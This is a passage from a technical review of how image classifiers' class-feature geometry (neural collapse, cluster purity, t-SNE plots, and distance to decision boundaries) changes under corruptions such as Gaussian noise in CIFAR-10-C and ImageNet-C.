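| NC3 | The last layer's weights for each class line up with its class mean | w(c) becomes proportional to μ(c) − μ |
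| NC4 | The last layer picks the class whose mean is nearest | highest z(c) ↔ smallest ‖h − μ(c)‖ |

The angles in NC2 are the widest that C vectors can all form with one another. Two class means lie on opposite sides of the global mean, as in the one-dimensional example, and three form an equilateral triangle around it. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. This arrangement needs at least C − 1 features, so the 64 features of a small ResNet are enough for CIFAR-10. But Kim and Yoon note in *MahaVar* (2026) that a common size of vision transformer has 768 features, too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

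NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3. The squared distance from a feature vector h to a class mean is

‖h − μ(c)‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2 (μ(c) − μ) · (h − μ) + ‖μ(c) − μ‖²

On the right-hand side, ‖h − μ‖² doesn't depend on the class, and ‖μ(c) − μ‖² is equal for all classes by NC2, so the class with the nearest mean is the one with the largest dot product (μ(c) − μ) · (h − μ). By NC3, this class also has the highest logit, once the constants b(c) have adjusted to the global mean.

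The usual measure of NC1 is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_B is the between-class covariance, which records how much the class means vary around the global mean. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Papyan and colleagues describe the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, so lower values mean better separation. In the one-dimensional example, Σ_W is 1, Σ_B is 4 and C is 2, which gives 0.125. The value rises to 0.5 if the means move together or the spread doubles, and a common shift leaves it at 0.125.

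Test accuracy often improved a little while the collapse continued. The ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.7% to 89.4%, though two of the three ImageNet networks became less accurate. Papyan and colleagues argued that the collapsed arrangement protects a network against random noise, but their robustness experiment used adversarial perturbations instead.

Collapse happens on the training images and doesn't fully carry over to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured within-class variance divided by between-class variance, which is 1/F when the classes are equally large. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio appeared to approach zero on the training images but not on the clean test images. As they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test features became more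 compact and the training features became less compact. Clean test images are therefore a fair baseline for corrupted ones, since their features already scatter more widely than those of the training images.

A network can be accurate without collapsed features. Hui and colleagues point out that two networks can have identical decision boundaries even if only one has collapsed, because features can spread out a good deal without crossing a boundary.

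### Four questions with different answers

Where collapse is complete, the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Are the classes compact?
- Are their means far apart?
- Can some linear classifier separate them?
- Does the trained last layer separate them?

On other images the answers can differ, so evidence on one question doesn't settle the others.

Compactness has to be judged against the distance between the class means. Two classes with means at −0.1 and +0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 are ten times as compact as those in the one-dimensional example, but even the best boundary misclassifies 15.9% of images. Classes with means at −8 and +8 and a standard deviation of 8 are much farther apart but have the same error rate.

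Classes can be far from compact and still be easy to separate with a linear classifier. Adding 63 features to the one-dimensional example, each with a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean in both classes, makes the within-class scatter 64 times as large and lowers F from 4 to 0.0625. But the extra features vary only parallel to the boundary, so a linear classifier that gives them zero weight still gets 2.3% of images wrong, as before. The usual NC1 measure also stays at 0.125, because the pseudo-inverse discards directions in which the class means don't differ. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) found that this measure behaved much like a simpler one that divides the total within-class variance by the squared distance between the means. That agreement depends on the networks tested, since the simpler measure rises 64-fold in the 64-feature example.

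Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, observed something similar in real networks. They studied networks that had learned from images without labels, and found that variance along the lines between class means shrank sharply in training while the total within-class variance stayed large. Their measure for two classes i and j is

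V(i, j) = (variance of class i along the line from μ(i) to μ(j)) / ‖μ(i) − μ(j)‖²

A boundary halfway between the two means misclassifies at most a fraction 4V of class i, whatever the shape of the distribution. Luthra and colleagues proved that no smaller multiple of V holds in general. Variances alone limit the error only loosely. In the one-dimensional example, V is 1/16, so the error is guaranteed to be at most 25%, but with bell curves it is 2.3%.

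The rule that assigns each image to the nearest class mean is a linear classifier, so the best linear classifier does at least as well. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats success with this rule as a weaker form of neural collapse, because the classes needn't contract to points. Kim and Yoon use the fact that the rule makes no mistakes if all the class means are a distance K apart and every image lies less than K/2 from its own class mean.

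To test whether a linear classifier can separate the classes, researchers usually train a linear probe, which is a new linear classifier on frozen features, and measure its accuracy on held-out images. Kapil and Upla's experiment shows that probes and scatter measures can disagree. They trained a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes for 100 epochs and measured it on a fixed set of 1,000 validation images. Probe accuracy, averaged over the layers, rose throughout training, so the classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier, even though the average Fisher ratio fell until about halfway and then rose. The average distance between class means levelled off after about 20 epochs. The scatter figures are rough because the validation set had only about ten images per class.

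A successful linear probe doesn't show that the trained last layer works. In the shifted example, a new boundary misclassifies 2.3% of images, while the old one misclassifies 25%. The last layer's weights still point to where the class means were on clean images, so a corruption can undo NC3 without making the classes overlap. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that features move away from the weight vector of their true class, and that this mismatch grows with the size of the shift. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls such a mismatch a key reason for lost accuracy. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the classes are still separated, because individual feature vectors also move away from their weight vectors when the classes spread out or their means move together.

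### Cluster purity

Some studies of separation group the features without using the labels and then check the groups against the true classes. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, link any two feature vectors that are closer than a threshold, and count each connected group as a cluster. Let n(k, c) be the number of images of class c in cluster k. Then

purity = (1/N) Σ max n(k, c), taking the largest class in each cluster k and summing over clusters

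per-class purity = (1/C) Σ [max n(k, c) / N(c)], taking the largest share of each class c in any one cluster and summing over classes

Purity is low when clusters mix classes, while per-class purity is low when classes split into several clusters. Despite its name, per-class purity is not purity calculated separately for each class.

Purity can be high even when no images are grouped together. Suppose there are 200 images, 20 from each of ten classes, and every image forms its own cluster. Purity is then 200/200 = 1, because each image belongs to its cluster's most common class. Per-class purity is 1/20 = 0.05, because no cluster contains more than one of the 20 images in a class. If all the images fall into a single cluster instead, per-class purity is 1 and purity is 20/200 = 0.1. Athreya and Rosen prove that splitting a cluster never lowers purity and never raises their homogeneity measure,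 which equals per-class purity when the classes are equally large.

Their vision transformer shows why both purity and homogeneity matter. On 200 clean CIFAR-10 images, the features in its earliest layer formed 199 clusters, with a purity of 1.00 and a homogeneity of 0.05. In its last layer they formed 33 clusters, with a purity of 0.96 and a homogeneity of 0.87. Judged by purity alone, the earliest layer would seem to organise the classes slightly better, although nearly every image there was in its own cluster.

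Cluster measures also depend on the number of images and the type of distance. When Athreya and Rosen increased the sample from 250 to 2,000 images, the number of clusters in the last layer rose from 23 to 464, so only samples of equal size are comparable. By default they use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A common shift, which adds the same vector to every point, leaves straight-line distances unchanged but can greatly alter cosine distances. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1, but adding (10, 10) to both reduces it to 0.005. With cosine distance, a change in the clusters may therefore be partly due to a common shift.

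### Why two-dimensional plots are weak evidence

Many papers illustrate class separation by plotting images as dots, coloured by class. Since the features have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, these papers use a method such as t-SNE or UMAP to arrange the dots on a plane so that near neighbours in feature space stay close together.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly separated data and barely separated data can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot. If d(i, j) is the distance between points i and j, t-SNE gives j the following weight as a neighbour of i:

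exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−d(i, m)² / 2σ(i)²), summing over all other points m

where σ(i) sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same number to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which cancels. The weights don't change, so the plot doesn't either.

A t-SNE plot can hide a large loss of class separation, which the silhouette score can measure. For each point, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to the point's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. Scores near 1 mean clear separation and scores near 0 mean hardly any. If all squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them, then a = 1, b = 3 and the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance reduces the score to 0.04 without changing the plot. Random noise can have a similar effect. Independent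 noise of variance t² in each of p features adds about 2pt² to every squared distance, so the within-class spread grows while the plot may change little.

Small changes in the data can also alter the plot drastically. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and got very different plots by changing the distances by no more than about 1%. In another test, adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the clusters in the plot. Plots of clean and corrupted features may therefore differ more than the features themselves do. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE keeps round, well-separated clusters apart, but they don't make it safe to infer clusters in the data from clusters in a plot.

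UMAP plots have similar problems. Chari and Pachter, cited by Bergam and colleagues, found that t-SNE and UMAP often misrepresent clusters and neighbourhoods in genetic data. Athreya and Rosen note that both methods involve randomness and are sensitive to their settings.

Even an accurate plot of the features does not show the last layer's decision boundaries. t-SNE uses only the distances between points, so a plot of corrupted images alone does not change when their features all shift by the same amount in the same direction, even if that shift raises the error from 2.3% to 25%.

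## What happens to class clusters when images are corrupted

As corruption gets more severe, a vision transformer's features for each class break up into more and smaller clusters, and its accuracy falls. Athreya and Rosen measured both on CIFAR-10-C, using a transformer pretrained on a large collection of ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. For each condition, they drew 200 test images, 20 per class, and clustered the outputs of the last encoder layer by cosine distance. The table gives averages over three random draws. Purity drops when clusters mix classes, and per-class purity drops when a class splits across clusters.

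| Corruption | Severity | Clusters | Per-class purity | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 95.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.7% |
| | 3 | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75.2% |
| | 5 | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68.3% |
| Motion blur | 1 | 34 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 93.8% |
| | 3 | 76 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 85.7% |
| | 5 | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 81.8% |
| Fog | 1 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 95.2% |
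| | 3 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 92.2% |
| | 5 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 75.8% |
| JPEG compression | 1 | 57 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 89.2% |
| | 3 | 77 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 85.2% |
| | 5 | 89 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 80.0% |

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the network formed almost four times as many clusters as on clean images, and the largest cluster of a typical class held 37% of the class's images instead of 87%. Fog changed the clusters very little up to severity 3. At severity 5, however, it reduced accuracy more than motion blur or JPEG compression did, although Athreya and Rosen rank it as the mildest of the four corruptions. Small differences in the number of clusters mean little, because the count ranged from 18 to 52 in a separate test on ten draws of clean images.

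Per-class purity has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across the 13 rows. Athreya and Rosen describe purity as an indicator of damage that doesn't depend on accuracy, but computing it requires the true labels, and anyone who has those can compute accuracy directly. Fragmented clusters don't always accompany errors, either. On 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, two other transformers in the same study formed 200 and 66 clusters, though both were about 97% accurate.

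### Whether the classes shatter or mix

Athreya and Rosen conclude that class clusters "shatter rather than mix", because purity stays between 0.92 and 0.96 in every condition. High purity is weak evidence for this, because most clusters are tiny. At severity 5 of Gaussian noise, the largest cluster of each class holds 7.4 of its 20 images on average. Those ten clusters hold about 74 images, leaving about 126 for the other 118 clusters. At least 110 of the 200 images must therefore be alone in their cluster, and a cluster of one image is always pure. Even if the larger clusters mixed classes at random, purity would be about 0.7.

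A fairer test leaves out images that are alone in their cluster. With a purity of 0.95, about 10 of the 200 noisy images are in a cluster where another class is more common. All 10 must be among the 90 or so images that share a cluster, so about 11% of the grouped images are misplaced. The same estimate for clean images is 8 of about 180, or 4%. At severity 5, it is 13% for fog, 8% for motion blur and 6% for JPEG compression. These percentages are based on only a few images per draw, but they suggest that classes mix more as clusters break up.

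The choice of threshold also keeps purity high. A higher threshold links more images into chains, so it gives fewer and larger clusters. Athreya and Rosen use the true labels to pick the threshold with the highest score:

score = 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity

Homogeneity here is the same as per-class purity. If each of the 200 images forms its own cluster, the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. If the ten classes merge into five clusters of two complete classes each, the score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The first score is higher, so a network whose classes had merged in pairs would appear in the results as shattered and pure, unless a threshold in between scored better.

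The score also sets a lower limit on purity. A threshold near zero is always available and scores 0.715, so the chosen threshold must score at least that much. When per-class purity is 0.37, purity therefore can't be below 0.86. This assumes the table uses the best-scoring threshold throughout, which is likely because its clean row matches the values Athreya and Rosen report elsewhere for that threshold.

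Their own noise tests, on the same layer of the same network, do show classes merging. In diagrams of how clusters join as the threshold rises, classes merge sooner under Gaussian noise than on clean images. When salt-and-pepper noise turned 10% of the pixels black or white, accuracy fell to 62.0%, and most classes merged early into one cluster.

The findings that corruption shatters classes and that it mixes them are compatible, because which one appears depends on the threshold. A class forms one cluster only when the threshold is large enough to bridge the widest gap in its chain of images, but two classes merge as soon as the threshold reaches the distance between their closest images. On clean images, a range of thresholds roughly keeps each class together and separate from the others. Under heavy corruption no such range exists, so a low threshold breaks up the classes and a high one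 merges them.

### The same noise level with different results

In their own tests, Athreya and Rosen used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 91.5% with their noise and 68.3% with the benchmark's. Random sampling would shift each figure by only about 2 points, so it can't explain the 23-point gap.

The most likely explanation is the order of enlarging the images and adding noise. The transformer needs CIFAR-10 images enlarged sevenfold, and the benchmark's noise is already in the small images. Athreya and Rosen write that they applied their noise per pixel, but not whether before or after enlarging. If they added it afterward, averaging over the enlarged pixels cut its standard deviation to a seventh, about 0.014. This is well below the 0.04 of severity 1, where accuracy was 88.7%, so an accuracy of 91.5% would be plausible.

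They may instead have added the noise after rescaling pixel values to between −1 and 1, a common step for such models. That would halve the effective noise to 0.05, slightly more than at severity 1. The expected accuracy would then be a little below 88.7%, which is too close to 91.5% to distinguish clearly with a sample of 200 images. The noise still lowered the accuracy of their ResNet-50 from 89.5% to 63.0%, so it was not negligible for every network.

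In either case, the transformer's classes began to merge early under noise that was probably much weaker than severity 5. This makes it more likely that the benchmark's stronger noise also mixes them.

### The angle between features and class weights

Clusters describe how images lie relative to one another, while the prediction depends on how they lie relative to the last layer's weight vectors. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* measured this on ImageNet-C. It scales an image's feature vector h and the weight vector w(k) of class k to length 1 and takes the distance between them:

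d(k) = ‖h/‖h‖ − w(k)/‖w(k)‖‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ(k))

where θ(k) is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

Under Gaussian noise and snow at severity 5, misclassified images were much farther from the weight vector of their true class than from that of the predicted class. This is true almost by definition. Without the constant b(k), which the paper leaves out, the logit of class k is ‖h‖ ‖w(k)‖ cos θ(k). If all the weight vectors are equally long, the network predicts the class with the smallest angle, so a misclassified image has to be closer to the wrong weight vector than to the correct one.

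Misclassified images were farther from the weight vector of their predicted class than correctly classified images were from theirs, so the errors tend to lie between classes. As severity increased from 1 to 5, the gap widened between a misclassified image's distance to its true class and its distance to its predicted class. A typical error at high severity therefore lies well beyond the decision boundary.

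The paper concludes that this misalignment is the main cause of the lost accuracy. But any of the three basic changes in the features would widen the gap. In the one-dimensional example with class means at −2 and +2, the average misclassified image lies 0.37 beyond the boundary. This distance grows to 0.53 if the means move to −1 and +1, to 1.05 if the spread doubles, and to 0.80 if both classes shift by +2.

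There is little evidence on neural collapse in corrupted images, and some of it comes from the same paper, *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*. Papyan and colleagues had found that the mean features of each class line up with that class's weight vector late in training. The paper extends this finding to single images. In several networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the distance between a training image's features and the weight vector of its class fell toward zero. Corrupted images at severity 5 don't have this alignment. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to corruption, because Hui and colleagues found that new clean images don't fully collapse either, and the paper's comparison at severity 5 includes only corrupted images.

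### Comparing an image with its corrupted copy

Zhang and colleagues compared the features of each clean image with those of its corrupted copy. They used CLIP's image encoder, which wasn't trained only on clean images, and kept its weights fixed. A classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images turned CLIP's 512 output features into scores for a set of visual concepts, then used those scores to choose a label. It labeled 94.8% of clean images correctly. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted features, and the classifier's accuracy on the corrupted images.

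| Severity | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | JPEG compression | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 / 81% | 0.97 / 91% | 0.92 / 84% | 0.99 / 95% |
| 2 | 0.86 / 67% | 0.94 / 86% | 0.89 / 77% | 0.97 / 93% |
| 3 | 0.84 / 54% | 0.92 / 79% | 0.89 / 75% | 0.95 / 91% |
| 4 | 0.83 / 46% | 0.92 / 79% | 0.88 / 71% | 0.93 / 87% |
| 5 | 0.82 / 40% | 0.89 / 72% | 0.86 / 66% | 0.89 / 74% |

Gaussian noise at severity 1, the mildest level, moves the features about 28 degrees from their clean direction (a cosine similarity of 0.88), and severity 5 increases the angle only to about 35 degrees. But accuracy falls by 14 points from clean images to severity 1 and by another 41 points from there to severity 5. One possible explanation is that the first 28 degrees use up most of the margin between an image and the decision boundary, so a small further change pushes many images across.

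Similarity doesn't determine accuracy, though. Zhang and colleagues also designed their own corruptions, such as a regular grid of dead pixels. At severity 5, the grid left a similarity of 0.81 and an accuracy of 23%, compared with 0.82 and 40% for Gaussian noise. The relationship also differs between datasets. At a similarity of 0.82, Gaussian noise left 42% of the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 64% on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 70% to 45%.

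The similarity between each image and its noisy copy can't show whether the classes overlap. If noise added the same vector to every image's features, every similarity could fall while the classes stayed as separate as before. If it instead moved each image's features by the same amount but in different directions, the similarities could be the same while the classes spread out. Comparing 0.82 with the similarity between clean images of different classes would help show whether it reflects a small or a large change.

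Indirect evidence suggests that corrupted images move partly in the same direction. *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) studied networks that learn from clean labelled images of some classes and an unlabelled pool of images of all classes. Wang corrupted a quarter of the pool at severity 5. On CIFAR-10, where five of the ten classes had labels, an existing method, SimGCD, correctly classified 96.3% of the clean images from those five classes but 0.0% of the corrupted ones. Random guessing would have got about 10% right, so the network must have assigned the corrupted images to other classes quite consistently.

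Wang suggests that a corruption can move an image's features farther than a change of class would, so that corrupted images resemble one another more than they resemble clean images of their own class. A CIFAR-100 result with Gaussian noise fits this idea. When Wang added labelled noisy copies of the known classes to the training set, accuracy on noisy images of those classes rose from 2.6% to 61.0%. Accuracy on noisy images of the unlabelled classes fell from 8.2% to 0.0%, probably because the network now assigned them to the known classes.

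These networks were trained on a pool that included corrupted images, and SimGCD could assign those images to the unlabeled classes. A clean-trained classifier has no corrupted training images and no unlabeled classes, so its features may group corrupted images differently. Each of Wang's figures also comes from a single training run.

### Forecasts from clean features

If researchers could predict the damage from corruption using only the features of clean images, they could compare networks without first choosing a set of corruptions. This would be most useful for noise, where accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of the damage.

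*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* looked for such a forecast in the features of clean images. It measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes after a random projection, which compresses the features into fewer dimensions. The critical number N is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes stay separable at least half the time, so a lower N means better separation. It depends on the shape of the classes:

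N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, D is their effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions of variation within a class that affect how easily it can be separated), and R is their effective radius, or how far they spread. Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1, and a higher utility makes the classes easier to separate. With P = 10, D = 20, R = 1 and Ψ = 1, N is 100. If D falls to 10, N falls to 50.

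The researchers trained five kinds of network on datasets such as CIFAR-10 with many settings, then tested the features on classes the networks had never seen, such as those in CIFAR-100. Networks with a lower effective dimension and lower utility did worse on the new classes. These two measures predicted the results much better than clean accuracy did. The pattern also held for pairs of published ImageNet networks with the same architecture. Where the older version had the higher dimension and utility, it did better on new classes, even though the newer version was more accurate on ImageNet.

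The finding on dimension is a little surprising, because a lower dimension makes the original classes easier to separate. It suggests that networks can compress their features so much that they lose detail needed for new classes. Papyan and colleagues had argued that compact features should protect a network against random noise. Both could be true, since recognizing a new class needs detail that may not be necessary for recognizing a noisy picture of an old one.

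For the same reason, a forecast for new classes may not apply to corrupted images of the original classes. The test on new classes also used linear probes, which can correct for a shift shared by all classes. A classifier trained on clean images keeps its old last layer and can't make that correction, so the test can't be used to forecast the damage that corruption does through such a shift.

### Cluster size, distance between classes and shift

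The most direct measurements of how class geometry changes with noise level come from much simpler images. In *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer on 7,500 clean MNIST handwritten digits, with every pixel turned black or white. They then inverted a growing share of the pixels in the test images. They measured the features just before the last layer (100 numbers in the convolutional network and 128 in the transformer) and averaged the results over ten runs.

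The convolutional network and the transformer both classified more than 96% of the clean test images correctly. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to chance once 15% of the pixels were inverted. The transformer still classified about 69% of images correctly with 20% of the pixels inverted, and about 43% with 30% inverted. Over the same range, the clusters grew and the class means moved closer together, relative to the total spread of the features.

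Tsybina and colleagues define cluster size as the average distance from an image to its class mean, and cluster distance as the average distance between pairs of class means. They divide both by the square root of the total variance of the features. Ten equally large classes that had collapsed completely would have a size of 0 and a distance of 1.49. For the transformer at 30% noise, the size was 0.84 and the distance 0.73. These values imply a Fisher ratio of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so the variance within classes was about two and a half to three times the variance between them. The closest class means were only 0.35 apart, less than half the average, so the classes had also lost the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts.

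Dividing by the total spread keeps the measures from changing when all the features merely shrink or grow. But it also hides whether the means moved closer together or the spread grew, as in the earlier example with class means at −2 and +2. In the table, the shift is the average distance the class means move, before any division.

| Case | Cluster size | Distance between means | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
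| Clean images | 0.36 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Means move to −1 and +1 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Spread doubles | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Both classes shift by +1 | 0.36 | 1.79 | 1 |

Halving the distance between the means and doubling the spread give exactly the same size and distance. The average shift would distinguish the two cases in this example, but it is unreliable when a common shift may also be present, because a common shift moves the class means too.

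Tsybina and colleagues measured how far each class mean moved from its clean position, averaged these distances over the classes, and again divided by the total spread. This average shift was much larger for the two ordinary networks than for versions with a noise-filtering stage in front. Because it counts movement in any direction, means that move toward one another can score as high as means that all move the same way. Averaging the movements as vectors before taking the length would isolate the common shift. Movements of +1 and −1 would then give 0, while two movements of +1 would still give 1.

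Researchers have directly measured only the combined effect of two of the three possible changes, closer class means and wider spread within classes, and only in small networks on black-and-white digits. They have also measured that the class means move, but not how much of this movement all the classes share. CIFAR-10-C could be used to separate the three changes because every corrupted image has a label and a clean original. For each corruption and severity, one could separately report the distance between class means, the within-class spread and the length of the average displacement, each divided by the total spread of the clean features rather than the corrupted ones.

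## How random noise carries an image across a decision boundary

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, but it still causes errors because part of the random movement always lies along the direction to the nearest decision boundary. Ford and colleagues calculated how many errors the noise should cause if the boundary is flat, then compared the result with real networks.

### The flat-boundary model

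Take a correctly classified image at a distance d from a flat boundary. Let u be the direction straight toward the boundary, written as 3,072 numbers whose squares add up to 1. Noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in this direction by

σ × [u(1) ε(1) + … + u(3072) ε(3072)]

where each ε(i) is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weighted sum of such draws also follows a bell curve, with a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. Here that sum is 1, so the movement toward the boundary has a standard deviation of σ, the same as the noise in a single pixel. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary and changes nothing. The classifier makes an error when the movement toward the boundary is larger than d, which happens with probability

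error = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Turned round, the formula gives the distance from the error rate: d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error).

In Ford and colleagues' main example, a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The boundary must then be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, almost 24 times as far, but nearly all of that distance is parallel to the boundary. In three dimensions, the same noise would move an image by about 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. Adding dimensions moves the noisy copies farther from the original without changing the error rate.

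If σ doubles to 0.2, the same boundary is only 1.16 standard deviations away, and the error rises from 1% to 12%. Doubling σ again raises the error to 28%.

### From single images to an accuracy curve

Images in a test set lie at different distances from the boundary. The table gives the formula's predicted error for three distances at the five severities of Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The last column gives the accuracy on a hypothetical test set with a third of its images at each distance.

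| Severity | σ | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 | Accuracy of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 10.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 20.2% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 26.6% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 28.9% | 13.3% | 1.3% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 83.7% |

Accuracy falls smoothly as noise increases. The images closest to the boundary account for about 94% of the errors at severity 1 but only 63% at severity 5, because stronger noise also pushes more distant images across it.

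A smooth curve of this kind is weak evidence that real boundaries are flat. Athreya and Rosen's vision transformer got 11.3%, 24.8% and 31.7% of images wrong at severities 1, 3 and 5 of Gaussian noise. A flat-boundary model that places every image at a distance of 0.05 gives 10.6%, 26.6% and 30.9%, close to the measured rates. But the images can't all be at the same distance, and this model makes no errors on clean images, while the transformer got 4.2% wrong. Since even a false model can fit the accuracy curve, a proper test has to measure the distance and the noise error separately for each image.

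### Measured distances in trained networks

Ford and colleagues ran this test on five networks. Three were wide residual networks for CIFAR-10, one with standard training, one trained with Gaussian noise, and one trained on adversarial perturbations of the images (adversarial training). The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one trained with noise and one without. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's loss.

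If the boundary is flat, the nearest error should be at 2.33σ. For most images, the measured distance was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The measured distances are upper limits because an attack can miss the nearest error. The attack also searched only up to a distance of 1.

The agreement can be rough for single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies with σ = 0.04 as "frog". A flat boundary would then be 0.115 away, but the attack found an error at 0.159. (Ford and colleagues give the prediction as 0.081, which would match an error rate of 2.1%.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, they predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246 and found one at 0.189. When they let the attack aim for any wrong class, it found an "indri" error at only 0.024, so the error rate in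 noise for one wrong class doesn't measure how close the other classes are.

Ford and colleagues also averaged many misclassified noisy copies of one image, made with σ = 0.05. If these errors share a boundary, averaging should cancel the movement parallel to it and keep the movement across it. The average was still misclassified, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.77 for a single copy. The nearest error that the attack found was 0.12 from the clean image, and the flat-boundary model predicts 0.106 from the 1.7% error rate at this noise level.

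The tests cover noise that causes 1% error on each image, so they don't establish that boundaries stay flat under noise strong enough to change most predictions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, tested a range of noise levels on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They replaced the network around each image with a linear approximation and compared the error it predicted under noise with the error measured from 10,000 random draws. The approximation was accurate for weak noise but less so as the noise grew. It was more accurate when built from the network's average behaviour on noisy copies instead of its slope at the clean image. It also stayed accurate at higher noise levels in networks trained to be more robust.

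Robustness to noise varied by class in the same ResNet-18, and images of frogs were much more robust than images of airplanes. The least robust images tended to have neutral colours and an object similar in colour to its background. Both differences fit the flat-boundary model if the less robust images lie closer to a boundary.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A theorem about bell curves gives part of the link between noise and nearby errors without assuming a flat boundary. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, with μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that

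median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

whatever shape the set of errors has. The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. To keep the errors more than 0.5 away from half of the copies, a classifier would need an error rate below about 3 in 10 million.

The theorem concerns the noisy copies and proves nothing about how far the clean image is from an error. Suppose a classifier were wrong on every point more than 5.70 from the clean image and right on every closer point. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would be farther away than that, so the noise error would again be 1%. A typical copy would be only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.70 from one. The evidence that clean images have errors nearby comes from the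 measurements.

Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the limit by running the attack from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the largest that the theorem allows. A boundary with a different shape but the same rate of noise errors could therefore keep errors only slightly farther from the noisy images.

### Noise training and adversarial training

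If noise errors and adversarial errors share a boundary, moving that boundary away from the images should reduce both. In Ford and colleagues' tests, training on noisy images and adversarial training each increased the amount of noise the classifier tolerated and the distance from an image to the nearest error. Noise training had more effect on noise tolerance, while adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

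Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images with shot noise was 59.3% with standard training, 82.8% with adversarial training and 91.8% with training on noise of up to σ = 0.1. The averages across 15 corruptions, excluding Gaussian noise, were 76.3%, 80.9% and 81.2%, respectively. Adversarial training and noise training both lowered accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions, probably because of a trade-off between fine and coarse patterns. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to as few as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images.

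Training on noise doesn't remove the errors. A wide residual network trained and tested at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Errors were also spread across many images. For another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had a noise error of at least 0.1%. If the boundary were flat, these images would be within 0.31 of an error.

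Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that had turned out not to protect against adversarial attacks. These defences had seemed to work because they hid the gradients that guide the attacks. None improved accuracy on noisy images, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about them.

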